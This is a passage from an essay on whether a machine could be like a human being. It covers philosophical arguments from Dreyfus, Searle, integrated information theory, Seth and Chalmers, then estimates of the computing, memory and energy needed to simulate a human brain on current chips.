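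Something can be possible in principle but never in practice. In principle, everything a computer does could be predicted from a table, like those Turing described, listing which state follows each state. But the Manchester computer of Turing's time had about 10^50,000 possible states, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so nobody could write out the table. People can still mimic one computer on another because they can use a short description of how the machine works instead. Whether a person could mimic a brain likewise depends on whether there is a description of it short enough to store and use.

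The argument from physics does not provide a practical way to copy a brain. To follow the exact quantum state of just 300 interacting particles with two states each, an ordinary computer would have to store more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe. A quantum computer would avoid this storage problem, but to simulate a whole brain it would need roughly as many components as the brain has particles, about 10²⁶, and somebody would still have to measure the brain's starting state. A practical copy therefore has to leave out most of the physics. Neither Deutsch's principle nor Chalmers's premises determine how much it can safely leave out. If each neuron can be treated as a single point, the copy needs a wiring diagram and some numbers for each connection. If the chemistry inside each synapse matters, it needs far more data and computing.

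The learning route avoids the measurements but needs a method that works on human behaviour in the time available. Chalmers thought in 2010 that the greatest obstacle was finding the right algorithms rather than building faster hardware, and he admitted that every path to AI had proved surprisingly difficult. Van Rooij and colleagues are right to distinguish what is possible from what is feasible, though their proof does not show that the gap between the two cannot be closed.

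## Whether life, a body or experience sets a limit

Some critics accept that computers may become enormously capable but deny that a computer could be like a person, because it isn't alive, has no body, or feels nothing. Some of them predict that machines will keep failing at particular things people do, which a machine could disprove by succeeding. Others think a machine could behave exactly as a person does and still understand or feel nothing, so no success at a task would refute their view.

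### Know-how that nobody has written down

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus began attacking AI research in the 1960s, when most researchers were writing facts and rules into programs. The University of Houston's *Dreyfus Class Presentation 1/26/98* (1998) traces the tradition he opposed back to Socrates, who thought that understanding piety meant knowing the rules that separate pious acts from impious ones. The people he questioned could never state such rules, and Plato concluded that they must know them unconsciously. Dreyfus thought that for most everyday skills there were no such rules to find. He argued roughly as follows:

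1. Much of what people know is know-how, such as how to ride a bicycle or how close to stand to a stranger. They can't state rules for it, and nothing suggests that they follow hidden ones.
2. A program of the kind researchers were writing has only the facts and rules that somebody put into it.
3. The program also has to work out which facts matter at the moment. If it needs a rule for that, it needs another rule to tell it when the first one applies, and so on without end.
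4. People escape this regress because they have bodies, needs and habits, which make some things stand out as important.
5. So a program that lacks these will not match ordinary human competence.

A waiter who sees a customer's sleeve catch fire knows at once to deal with the fire before serving the soup, though nobody ever taught him which matters more. If Dreyfus was right that machines would lack this kind of common sense, they would not perform as well as people, and an observer could tell them from people by their stupid mistakes.

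Turing had supplied part of an answer in 1950. He distinguished rules of conduct, such as stopping at a red light, which people can obey on purpose, from laws of behaviour, such as that a person will squeak if pinched. People may have no complete set of rules of conduct and still be subject to laws of behaviour, and a machine could work by laws of that kind, as neural networks do. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI* contrasts two ways of getting a computer to recognise strawberries. A programmer can write down that they are red, dimpled and a bit conical, or can show the machine many strawberries until it learns to recognise them. A network trained in the second way follows rules for multiplying and adding numbers, but none of those rules is about strawberries.

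The success of learned systems has therefore shown that Dreyfus was right about rule-writing, but it has undermined his conclusion about computers. He knew there was an alternative to writing rules. *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain*, an essay he wrote with his brother Stuart, described two opposed visions of the computer dating from the early 1950s. But he didn't think that replacing rules with something closer to life had solved the problem. Some researchers had tried to build AI on the ideas of the philosopher Martin Heidegger, from whom Dreyfus took much of his account of skill. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) concluded that they had failed too, and that the remedy was to follow Heidegger more closely.

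Language models are the hardest case for Dreyfus. They have no body and no needs, yet they usually pick out what matters in an ordinary conversation. They learned to do this from an immense written record of people doing it, not from rules. Dreyfus's defenders can reply that much know-how, such as the feel of a stiff bolt about to give, never gets written down. They can also reply that a machine that takes its sense of what matters from people doesn't have one of its own. The first reply is a prediction about physical skill, which can be tested with robots. The second concerns whether a machine is human-like, and there Dreyfus has a better case, because a machine would need something like a child's body and wants to learn what matters the way a child does.

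### Finding new uses for things

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, give a newer argument in the same spirit. It centres on affordances, which are the opportunities and obstacles that an agent meets in pursuing its goals. A chair affords sitting. It also affords reaching a light bulb, wedging a door shut, and keeping warm if there is an axe and a fireplace. The argument runs:

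1. General intelligence requires an agent to find new affordances and improvise with them.
2. What counts as an affordance depends on the agent's goals, abilities and surroundings.
3. Organisms have goals of their own because they have to keep themselves alive.
4. Nobody can list in advance all the uses that an object might have.
5. An algorithm can deal only with what somebody can define in advance.
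6. So no algorithm can find new affordances as organisms do, and a computer cannot reach AGI, even inside a robot.

The third step relies on a theory of what living things are. A cell makes enzymes, which control the reactions that keep the cell going, and those reactions make more enzymes. Biologists call a system that makes and repairs itself in this way *autopoietic*. A car factory isn't autopoietic, because it makes cars and not factories. Jaeger (2023) argues in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* that living systems can set their own goals because they make themselves.

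Roli and colleagues concede that computers may come to have impressive and quite general abilities. But they predict that machines will fail at problems whose solution requires using an object in a way nobody has described. Anybody can test this prediction by giving a machine such a problem.

The step about algorithms is weak, because a program can produce things without having a list of them. Nobody could list every English sentence, yet a short set of grammatical rules can generate sentences that no one has ever written. Roli and colleagues could answer that grammar works within a fixed vocabulary, while the uses of a chair don't belong to any fixed set. But whatever a robot does with a chair is a sequence of movements, and it combines these from a limited stock, as a person does with a limited stock of muscles. It can try a sequence that leaves the chair against a door and find that the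 door stays shut, even if nobody had listed "wedge" as a use. Whether it would find a good use quickly enough is a practical question, which an argument about lists can't settle.

Roli and colleagues' example of human insight has a similar weakness. They describe a riddle in which rows of digits stand for numbers. It has no simple algebraic solution, but it is easy to solve by looking at the digits' shapes and counting the closed loops, so that a 6 scores one and an 8 scores two. Roli and colleagues say that such an insight is not algorithmic. The riddle shows how much a change of viewpoint can help, but a program that handles digits both as numbers and as pictures could make the same change.

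The point about goals is harder to judge. Evolution gave people their need for food, so having goals from an outside source can't by itself disqualify a machine. A commenter in the LessWrong forum discussion *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* adds that a language model's weights already amount to an internal history on which it acts. That answers a complaint about memory, but the weights don't keep the model in existence the way a cell's reactions keep the cell in existence. This difference matters a great deal if the aim is the same body and development, because a machine that is never hungry and never heals would not live as a person does, even if it could use chairs well.

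### The Chinese room

John Searle's objection concerns a machine that has already succeeded. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes of the characters, copies out the characters that the book prescribes, and passes them back. The rules are so good that his answers read like those of a native speaker. From this Searle reasoned:

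1. The man does everything that a computer does when it runs a program for conversing in Chinese.
2. The man does not understand Chinese.
3. So running a program is never enough, by itself, to produce understanding.
4. Brains do produce understanding, through their causal powers.
5. So a machine that understood anything would need causal powers equal to the brain's, and designing a program would not supply them.

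Searle's own word was "intentionality", the property thoughts have of being about something. He did not say that machines can't think, but he held that anyone who wants to create a mind artificially has to duplicate what the brain does physically. His argument doesn't rule out a machine that performs as well as a person and behaves indistinguishably from one, since the room does both by assumption. It casts doubt on whether such a machine would understand anything. Understanding is close to subjective experience but not identical with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that people who reject Searle's link between understanding and consciousness might hold that a program can create the first without the second.

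According to the *systems reply*, the man is only one part of the system, and the whole system, including its rule book and notes, understands Chinese. The man doesn't understand Chinese, but no single neuron understands English either. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and work outdoors. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* quotes his conclusion that the system could not understand Chinese, because it would then be "just part of him".

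This doesn't follow. Suppose somebody asks the man in Chinese whether he likes tea. His answer depends on the rules he has memorised, not on whether he likes tea, and he doesn't know what he has said. His head holds two sets of opinions, his own and those expressed in the Chinese answers, so his own failure to understand is poor evidence about the second set. Searle thought it ridiculous that a man and some bits of paper could understand anything together, but intuition is a bad guide to a process on this scale. If the program needed a trillion steps of arithmetic for each word, a man who did one step a second would take about 32,000 years per word.

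According to the *robot reply*, the room lacks understanding because it has no contact with what the words are about. If the program controlled a robot that could see and pour tea, its word for tea would mean tea. Searle answered that the man inside would only receive more symbols, some from a camera without his knowing it, and would still understand nothing. Here too, the claim was that the robot would understand, not the man. Even if the robot reply is right, though, a program with no link to the world would lack understanding, so a machine might still need a body to understand.

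The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy also lists the *brain simulator reply*, in which the program simulates every neuron of a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle imagined the man operating water pipes arranged like the neurons, and denied that this system would understand Chinese either. So he would also deny that a whole brain emulation on a computer understands. But he never identified which of the brain's causal powers are needed for understanding, and without knowing that, nobody can say what an emulation leaves out.

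### Integrated information

Integrated information theory (IIT), which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi devised, does say which causal powers matter. Tononi and Koch (2014), in *Consciousness*, start from features that they take every experience to have, such as being unified, and work out what a physical system must be like to have them. They conclude that its parts must affect one another as a whole, to a degree that the theory measures with the quantity Φ ("phi"). In simplified form,

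Φ = min *D*(*S*, *S*ᶜ) over all cuts *c*,

where *S* is the system, *S*ᶜ is the same system after a cut that severs the connections running one way between two of its parts, and *D* measures how much the cut changes the system's causal workings. Φ is the damage done by the least damaging cut. If some cut changes nothing, Φ is zero, and according to IIT the system as a whole has no experience.

Two units, *A* and *B*, can be connected so that each keeps switching to the state the other was in a moment ago. Cutting the connection in either direction makes a difference, so Φ is above zero. A second system can produce the same results for three moments without a loop, by using a new pair of units for each moment and setting each pair's states from the pair before it. This takes three times as many units. Later pairs have no connections back to earlier ones, so a cut in that direction changes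 nothing, and Φ is zero. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015) describes a similar example by Tononi and Koch, in which two systems function alike but only one has any Φ. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) cites theorems showing that a computation can generally be carried out without feedback, although often not in practice.

An ordinary computer does have feedback in its circuits, so the case against it needs more steps:

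1. What a system experiences depends on the causal structure of its physical parts.
2. A computer that runs a brain emulation has the causal structure of its circuits. The neurons exist only in the software.
3. Those circuits have very little integration of the kind that Φ measures.
4. So the emulation would experience next to nothing, even if it behaved exactly like the person.

*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) explains the second step by saying that causal power, in IIT, depends on physical connections, regardless of the software running on them. In support, *On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness* (2025) cites a small worked model in which a standard computer simulates a simple integrated system, but the two have fundamentally different causal structures. If IIT is right, experience is the only target out of reach, and only for ordinary hardware. A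 machine with the right feedback physically built into its chips could have experience, whatever it was made of.

Evidence for such a theory is hard to find. A woman with a headache and her loop-free twin would describe a headache in the same words, so their reports could not show that only one of them had one. "On the utility of toy models for theories of consciousness" proposes judging theories by how well they explain the experience of healthy adults, whose consciousness is in little doubt. That could show which brain states go with which experiences. But in people, causal structure and function always change together, so the results would fit a functionalist theory just as well unless IIT explained the details better. Tononi and Koch also accept that some very simple systems have a little experience, which many people find harder to believe than functionalism.

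### Whether only living things have experience

The neuroscientist Anil Seth (2025), in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, asks whether AI systems could be conscious as well as intelligent. He thinks it unlikely for systems of the present kind. Seth defends biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. His case can be put in five steps:

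1. AI on ordinary computers can be conscious only if carrying out the right computation is enough for consciousness.
2. In a computer, engineers keep software and hardware apart. In a brain, nobody can find such a division, because what neurons do is bound up with how they stay alive.
3. A simulation of something usually lacks its physical effects. Nothing gets wet inside a computer that forecasts rain.
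4. Conscious perception consists of the brain's best guesses about the causes of its sensory signals. The most basic guesses concern the state of the body, and their job is to keep the organism alive, a task that goes right down to the single cell.
5. So consciousness probably depends on being alive.

Seth gives examples of how closely neurons combine signalling with survival. Some spikes seem to protect the neuron from a build-up of damaging chemicals. Nitric oxide, which many neurons use as a signal, drifts freely through cell membranes instead of crossing at a synapse, so a chip replacing a neuron would have to detect it at an impractical number of points. Seth also sees merit in an idea from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton. A program can run on any computer because computers constantly correct errors, which uses energy. Brains use so little energy that they probably don't work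 this way, and whatever a brain computes, if it computes at all, may be inseparable from that brain and die with it.

These examples show that it would be hard to build a chip that does a neuron's job, but they are weaker evidence that the chemistry matters for experience. A chip has no damaging chemicals to clear, but it could still fire whenever the neuron would have fired to clear them, and so send the same signals to the neurons next to it. The comparison with rain doesn't settle the matter either. A commenter on LessWrong, in the discussion of *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness*, points out that a simulated calculator really does add, and Seth agrees that a simulated computation is a real one. So the comparison works only if experience is more like rain than like addition, which is the point in dispute.

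Seth also remarks that every conscious being we know of is alive. This doesn't show that consciousness requires life, since everything that could play chess was also alive until the twentieth century.

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published Seth's article and invited commentaries on it, and several commentators accept less than he does. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, welcomes the view but argues that most of the properties Seth describes may not be unique to living systems, in which case a machine could have them without being alive. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, agrees that biology matters but thinks Seth was probably wrong to make prediction explain so much, an objection that would remove the fourth step. *Diverse Intelligence* is more sceptical and considers it very unlikely that anyone can set convincing limits on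 what materials could support consciousness. Seth says his case isn't conclusive. He allows for life that isn't based on carbon, and expects artificial consciousness to become more plausible as machines become more like brains or living things.

### Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, gives the best-known argument for applying functionalism, which defines mental states by what they do, to experience. "Qualia" is the philosophers' word for felt qualities, such as how red looks. The functional organisation of a system consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the way each state depends on earlier states and on inputs. Chalmers argues that two systems with the same organisation, at a level fine enough to fix how they would behave, have the same experiences. He argues by supposing the opposite:

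1. Suppose that a silicon copy of a woman's brain has the same organisation as the brain but no experience.
2. Surgeons replace one of her neurons with a chip that responds to every input as the neuron would. Then they replace a second and a third, until all of them are chips. Her organisation never changes, and so neither does her behaviour.
3. She had experiences at the start and has none at the end. Either they vanished at some particular neuron or they faded.
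4. If they vanished suddenly, swapping one neuron back and forth would switch her whole experience on and off. No known fundamental law of nature has a jump of that kind.
5. If they faded, then halfway through she is at a basketball game, exclaiming at the bright red shirts, while what she sees is a tepid pink. She is rational and attentive, nothing in her reasoning has gone wrong, and yet she is mistaken about everything she experiences.
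6. Both outcomes are hard to believe, so her experience most likely stays as it was.

Searle instead imagined that, at the halfway stage, the patient would try to cry out that she was going blind while her voice calmly reported a red object. Chalmers answers that her horror would involve a new belief, which would require some change in how her brain works. No such change occurs, because the remaining neurons do just what they did before.

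Someone might accept that the copy has experiences but say that it sees blue where she sees red. Chalmers therefore adds a second version of the thought experiment, which compares her brain with none of it replaced, with 10% replaced, and so on up to 100%. The ten steps from red to blue can't all be too small to notice, so at least one makes a noticeable difference. She then gets both versions of the tenth of the brain that differs at that step, one made of neurons and one of chips, with a switch between them. Each flip of the switch would change the colour she sees when she looks at an apple, but she wouldn't notice the change.

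Ned Block, whom Seth cites, objects that this assumes its conclusion. If experience depends on the material, her experience does change, and she may not notice. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010), Eric Schwitzgebel similarly finds it not at all absurd that she would miss the change, since the signals reaching the front of her brain are exactly the same. Her report that nothing has changed is poor evidence because the chips would make her say so either way.

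Chalmers answers this well by pointing out that the molecules in anybody's brain are always changing while the neurons go on doing the same jobs. If experience could change unnoticed whenever the material changes, ours might be changing now. An opponent can say that only the change from living cells to silicon matters, but then needs a reason for drawing the line there. The argument does not prove functionalism, and Chalmers presents it only as a plausibility argument. It does show that anyone who denies experience to a perfect copy must accept that a clear-headed person could be wrong about nearly everything she feels.

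A separate objection is that no chip could be a perfect replacement. Seth reports that the philosophers Peter Godfrey-Smith and Rosa Cao both argue this from facts such as the drifting nitric oxide. If each chip is slightly wrong, her behaviour changes along with her internal workings, and her experience need not stay the same. Chalmers replies that his principle covers only systems with the same organisation, so if silicon can't have it, the principle is still true. This is correct, but it makes the principle much less useful to anyone who wants to build a conscious machine. Mogensen observes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle could be true even if no system could be conscious without neurons and other brain cells.

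However, the replacement needn't be perfect. Real neurons' responses vary from day to day, and people remain conscious when coffee alters them. If the chips' errors stayed within that ordinary variation, the woman would still behave like herself and the puzzle about the halfway stage would return. But billions of small errors of the same kind might add up. Nobody will know whether they do until someone builds replacements, or models, good enough to test it.

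### What an experiment could decide

Much of the disagreement between Chalmers and the biological naturalists is therefore about what chips can do. According to course slides from Sorbonne Université, in March 2026 Godfrey-Smith rejected the idea that two systems doing exactly the same things, inside and out, could differ in whether they are conscious. Chalmers rejects it too. They disagree about whether anything other than living cells could do the same things as a brain, and experiments bear on that question.

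Seth mentions one way to approach it. Let *X* be the state of a system in fine detail, down to the chemistry, and *Y* a coarser description, such as which neurons are firing. The coarse description is *informationally closed* if

*I*(*Y*ₜ₊₁ ; *X*ₜ | *Y*ₜ) = 0,

which means that anyone who knows *Y* now learns nothing more about the next *Y* from the fine detail. Engineers design computers so that this holds, which is why programmers can ignore what goes on inside a transistor. If it held for firing neurons, a copy could leave out the chemistry and still behave as the brain does. Seth suspects that in brains it holds only partly or not at all. Then a copy would need finer detail, but it would not follow that no computer could run it.

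No such measurement would refute Searle or the supporters of IIT, because they expect a perfect copy to behave exactly like a human. Chalmers admits that his own experiment has the same limitation. Somebody could in principle install the switch in his head, but he already knows that he would report a constant red. A machine's testimony is even weaker evidence. A language model learns from what people have written about their feelings, so it would describe a toothache fluently whether or not it had ever felt anything.

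## How much computing a human brain would take

The fourth of the six conditions for a machine just like a human being is enough computing power and enough energy to run it. Engineers usually measure computing speed in floating-point operations per second (FLOP/s). One operation is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers. Estimates for the human brain range from about 10¹³ to about 10⁴³ FLOP/s, which looks too wide a range to be useful.

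Estimates vary mostly because people are answering different questions. Some estimate how much computing is enough to match the brain's performance on its tasks by any method. Others estimate how much is needed to reproduce the brain's mechanism, meaning the activity of its cells or perhaps its molecules, which can take enormously more computing.

Even the question about performance has no exact answer. Studying the brain can show that some amount of computing is enough, but not that a machine needs that much. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, compares the problem to planning a brick bridge when the only bridge anybody has seen is made of steel. The planner might work out that 100,000 bricks could do what the steel does, but she can't work out the minimum, because a cleverer design might need fewer.

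### Counting spikes at synapses

Carlsmith is a philosopher who made his estimate for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after consulting more than 30 experts. His main method assumes that a process inside a neuron affects what the brain can do only if it changes the signals that the neuron sends to other cells. A model can then keep the signals and leave out most of the chemistry. Spikes arriving at synapses carry much of the traffic, so he starts with

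FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per second at each synapse × operations per spike.

| Quantity | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁵ |
| Spikes per second at each synapse | 0.1 | 1 |
| Operations per spike | 1 | 100 |
| FLOP/s | 10¹³ | 10¹⁷ |

The number of synapses comes from roughly 100 billion neurons with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses each.

The firing rate is lower than many earlier writers assumed. Some used 100 spikes a second, which certain neurons reach, but the brain's energy supply limits the average. Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that neurons in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, have enough energy to average about 0.16 spikes a second, and that an average of 1.8 would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes. Recordings often show higher rates, but electrodes tend to pick up the most active cells. By one estimate, more than 90% of the neurons in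 a cat's primary visual cortex hardly ever fire. If the true average were 10 spikes a second, the top of Carlsmith's range would rise tenfold.

At the low end of the last input, each spike takes the computer one addition, which changes the next neuron's voltage by the strength of the synapse. The high end includes the 40 operations that the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar estimated for computing how a spike's effect builds up and fades over about 20 milliseconds, plus a margin for whatever else the simple model leaves out.

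A model also has to work out when each neuron fires. One of the simplest ways is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which treats the neuron as a single point whose voltage *u* leaks back towards a resting value *u*₀:

*τ* d*u*/d*t* = *u*₀ − *u* + *RI*

Here *I* is the incoming current, *R* the cell's resistance, and *τ* sets how fast the voltage leaks away. When *u* reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and *u* drops back. A computer moves forward in small steps of time Δ*t*:

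new *u* = *u* + (Δ*t*/*τ*)(*u*₀ − *u* + *RI*)

If the computer works out Δ*t*/*τ* once and stores it, each step takes five operations. With one-millisecond steps, that makes 5,000 FLOP/s for one neuron and 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s for 100 billion. The more realistic Hodgkin-Huxley model, which follows the flow of sodium and potassium through the cell's membrane, takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s per neuron, or roughly 10¹⁷ for the brain. The brain has at least a thousand synapses for every neuron, but modeling the neurons can take as much computing as modeling the synapses, because the computer updates the neurons at every step whether or not anything happens.

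Carlsmith thinks that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s plausibly covers all of this and learning, and that the brain's other signals, such as drifting chemicals, would add little. He thinks 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the brain's performance, and gives less than a 10% chance that a machine would need more than 10²¹. He warns that the experts he spoke to may lean towards low numbers, and that neuroscientists understand very little about how brains process information.

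The roboticist Hans Moravec made a rough estimate in 1988 by scaling up from the retina. He thought a computer could do the retina's job with 10⁹ calculations a second, and the whole brain's with 10¹⁴. But the retina may be a poor guide to the rest of the brain, and some recent network models of retinal cells need far more computing than he estimated.

The other method uses physics to set a ceiling. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at temperature *T* takes at least *kT* ln 2 of energy, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. At body temperature this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most

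20 / (3 × 10⁻²¹) ≈ 7 × 10²¹ bits a second.

Carlsmith thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more FLOP/s than such a limit, but he doesn't think the argument is airtight. He is right to hesitate, because a process that erases hardly any information can still take a great many operations to simulate. One example is calculating where every drop goes when water splashes into a glass.

### What it takes to imitate one neuron

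Work on single cells poses the largest challenge to the low figures. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks* (2021), David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London started with a detailed computer model of a pyramidal cell, a large type of neuron in the cortex. They fed random patterns of spikes into its synapses, recorded its response millisecond by millisecond, and trained artificial networks to predict that response. The networks needed five to eight layers to predict it well.

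Carlsmith reports that a seven-layer version of the network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the cell's voltage. Given one millisecond with a spike and one without, it assigned the higher spike probability to the correct one about 99% of the time. Much of the difficulty in imitating the cell came from NMDA receptors, whose effects last a long time and depend on the voltage around them. When Beniaguev and his colleagues removed these receptors from the cell, a network with a single hidden layer was enough.

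The result is good evidence against treating a cortical neuron as equivalent to one unit of an artificial network. The brain's 86 billion neurons and the units in an AI system are therefore very different things to compare. Taken at face value, the result also raises the estimate of how much computing a brain would take. Carlsmith estimates that this network, and two others that imitate cells in the retina, use roughly 10⁷ to 10¹⁰ FLOP/s per cell. For 100 billion neurons, that is 10¹⁸ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least a thousand times his best guess.

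But a brain may need less than that. The network imitated another computer model, and nobody knows how closely that model matches a living cell. The input was also random. In 2018 Balázs Ujfalussy and colleagues modelled a different type of pyramidal cell and gave it input like that in a living animal. They predicted the cell's voltage with more than 90% accuracy by adding up the inputs and passing the total through a single curve.

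The number of layers is also a poor measure of how much work a cell does. A neural network needs many units to multiply two long numbers, which a pocket calculator does with a small circuit. A machine that only has to perform as well as a person may not need to reproduce every neuron's exact output, since brains work despite a lot of noise.

### From spikes to molecules

Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap estimated how much computing a machine with the same mechanism as the brain would need, at several levels of detail. The table shows some of their figures beside newer ones.

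| What the model follows | FLOP/s | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| Signals needed to perform the brain's tasks | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | Carlsmith |
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Individual neurons and their spikes | 10¹⁸ | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| Neurons and synapses at human scale | 10¹⁹ | Zanichelli and colleagues |
| The chemicals of the cells' metabolism | 10²⁵ | Sandberg and Bostrom |
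| The states of protein complexes | 10²⁷ | Sandberg and Bostrom |
| The random behaviour of single molecules | 10⁴³ | Sandberg and Bostrom |

The 2008 figures are very rough. Carlsmith observes that the figure for spiking neurons doesn't fit the method used for the others. That method would multiply 10¹⁵ synapses by 10 operations and 1,000 steps a second to give 10¹⁹. Most participants in a workshop on brain emulation thought a copy would need a level of detail somewhere between spikes and metabolism, but the estimates for those two levels differ by a factor of ten million.

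*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates the computing needed for two models near the low end of the range. One uses leaky integrate-and-fire neurons. The other divides each neuron into five compartments, applies the Hodgkin-Huxley equations to each, and lets synapses weaken with use and recover over seconds. Neither estimate is an upper limit, because both models leave out the chemicals that adjust the activity of whole regions, the brain's non-neuronal cells, and the lasting changes in synapses that store memories. Without those changes, a person copied at either level could not form lasting new memories.

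The web summary of the same report gives one estimate for each animal: 5 to 10 petaFLOP/s for a mouse (a petaFLOP/s is 10¹⁵ FLOP/s), and about 10 exaFLOP/s, or 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, for a human. Estimates that agree on the biology can still differ a hundredfold, depending on how the program treats synapses at rest. A time-based program updates every synapse at every step, typically every 0.1 milliseconds. With 10¹⁵ synapses, that makes 10¹⁹ updates a second, which suggests that the summary's figure is for this method. An event-driven program, as in Carlsmith's calculation, updates a synapse only when a spike arrives. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that this reduces the computing needed by at least a couple of orders of magnitude, which would lower the requirement for the same mouse brain to about 0.1 petaFLOP/s or less.

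### Chips and supercomputers

Nvidia's H100, a chip that AI companies began buying in large numbers in 2022 and that newer chips now outperform, does about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision. One H100 therefore meets Carlsmith's best guess, and a hundred meet the top of his range. Meeting the estimate of 10¹⁹ FLOP/s takes 10,000 running at full speed. xAI's Colossus cluster had 100,000 at an early stage, enough for ten times that estimate. El Capitan, the American supercomputer that ranked first in the TOP500 in late 2024, reaches 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, about a sixth of the estimate, although the ranking requires 64-bit arithmetic, which is slower.

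A copy that had to simulate the metabolism of every cell would need about 100,000 clusters the size of that early Colossus. Simulating individual molecules is not feasible. Simulations that track individual atoms usually cover a few billionths of a second, and Zanichelli and colleagues think it unrealistic to simulate even one neuron that way for a useful length of time. They expect such simulations to help indirectly, by supplying measurements for simpler models.

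### Why memory may run out first

All these comparisons assume that the chip always has the numbers it needs at hand. Carlsmith states this assumption, and his estimate looks very different without it. If each synapse's strength takes one byte, the brain's synapses need 100 to 1,000 terabytes of memory, while an H100 has 80 gigabytes. The H100 could do all the arithmetic in his best guess but hold fewer than one synapse in a thousand. In an early large brain simulation, Eugene Izhikevich had no room for the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths, so his program regenerated the wiring at every time step.

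Zanichelli and colleagues estimate in their web summary that a human-scale model would need 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The supercomputer El Capitan has 5.4 petabytes, which is enough. Moving the data is harder. An H100 chip can read about 3 trillion bytes a second from its main memory and do about a quadrillion operations a second, so it has to do around 300 operations on each byte to use its full speed. Adding a synaptic strength to a voltage is one operation, so the arithmetic units would be idle nearly all the time.

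The chips also have to exchange spikes, because a neuron on one chip has synapses with neurons on thousands of other chips. A brain avoids much of this traffic by storing memories in the same synapses that pass on signals. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, every two years the peak speed of processors has roughly tripled, while the speed of memory has grown only 1.6 times and the speed of links between chips 1.4 times, a gap engineers call the memory wall.

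In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons estimates that a model with the simplest neurons would take about 20 graphics processors for a mouse brain and 20,000 for a human one, and that the processors would spend most of their time moving data. A 2024 test supports his estimate. Researchers at Fudan University ran 86 billion simple neurons on about 14,000 processors. The wiring was largely guessed, and each neuron had an average of 600 synapses, five to ten times fewer than in a real brain. The simulation ran 65 to 119 times slower than real time, so a minute of brain activity took up to about two hours. A copy this slow could still have the same mechanism as a brain, but it would not pass for a person in conversation.

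Chips modeled on nervous systems may help, since they keep memory next to the circuits that use it and do nothing until a spike arrives. Intel's Hala Point, at Sandia National Laboratories, has 1.15 billion artificial neurons and 128 billion synapses. It would need about 75 times as many neurons to match the brain, and nearly a thousand times as many synapses even by the low estimate of the brain's total. Computing only when spikes arrive saves less when many neurons fire at once, and it suits the Hodgkin-Huxley equations poorly because they describe a voltage that changes continuously.

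### Energy

An H100 draws up to 700 watts, as much as 35 brains. Twenty thousand of them draw up to 14 megawatts, as much as 700,000 brains, not counting cooling. El Capitan uses about 30 megawatts. If a program runs a hundred times slower than real time, each minute of simulated thought takes a hundred times as much energy.

The brain's advantage comes more from leaving most neurons silent most of the time and hardly moving data than from using less energy per operation. If its synapses handle 10¹⁴ spikes a second on 20 watts, each spike takes about 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules. An H100 at full speed uses about 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation, only about 3.5 times as much, although one spike may be worth many operations. Engineers could copy both of the brain's larger savings, so physics doesn't require the present gap. Companies already run computers that draw as much power as a human-scale machine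 would need, so the gap doesn't prevent anyone from building one, but it would make the machine a very expensive substitute for a person.

### Hardware without a program

In 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, more than the top of Carlsmith's range. It did not do what a person does, because nobody had a program that would make it do so. Carlsmith says that the computing power in all his estimates is enough only with the right software, which may be very hard to create.

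Developing the software also takes computing. One well-known network for recognising images needs about 10¹⁰ operations to classify a photograph, but training it took about 10¹⁹, a billion times more. An estimate of the computing needed to run a brain is therefore a poor guide to how much is needed to develop a program as capable as one. Fitting an emulation to measurements also takes a lot of computing, and Zanichelli and colleagues say the amount varies so much that they can't give a reliable general figure.

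A simple machine, at least, can be copied without anyone understanding how it works. In 2017 the neuroscientists Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording used the standard methods of their field to study a simulated microprocessor from the 1970s. They could record and alter any part of it, but they could not work out how it processed information. The simulation still ran old video games well, because enthusiasts had reconstructed the chip's circuit from photographs, which they could do because they knew how a transistor behaves.

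Nobody understands the behaviour of neurons and synapses well enough to simulate a brain accurately. The roundworm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and a chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple ones, according to Schons. Computers have been fast enough to simulate the worm for some forty years, yet no program reproduces its behaviour across a wide range of situations, mainly because the measurements needed to set the program's parameters are missing.

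## Attempts to copy animal nervous systems

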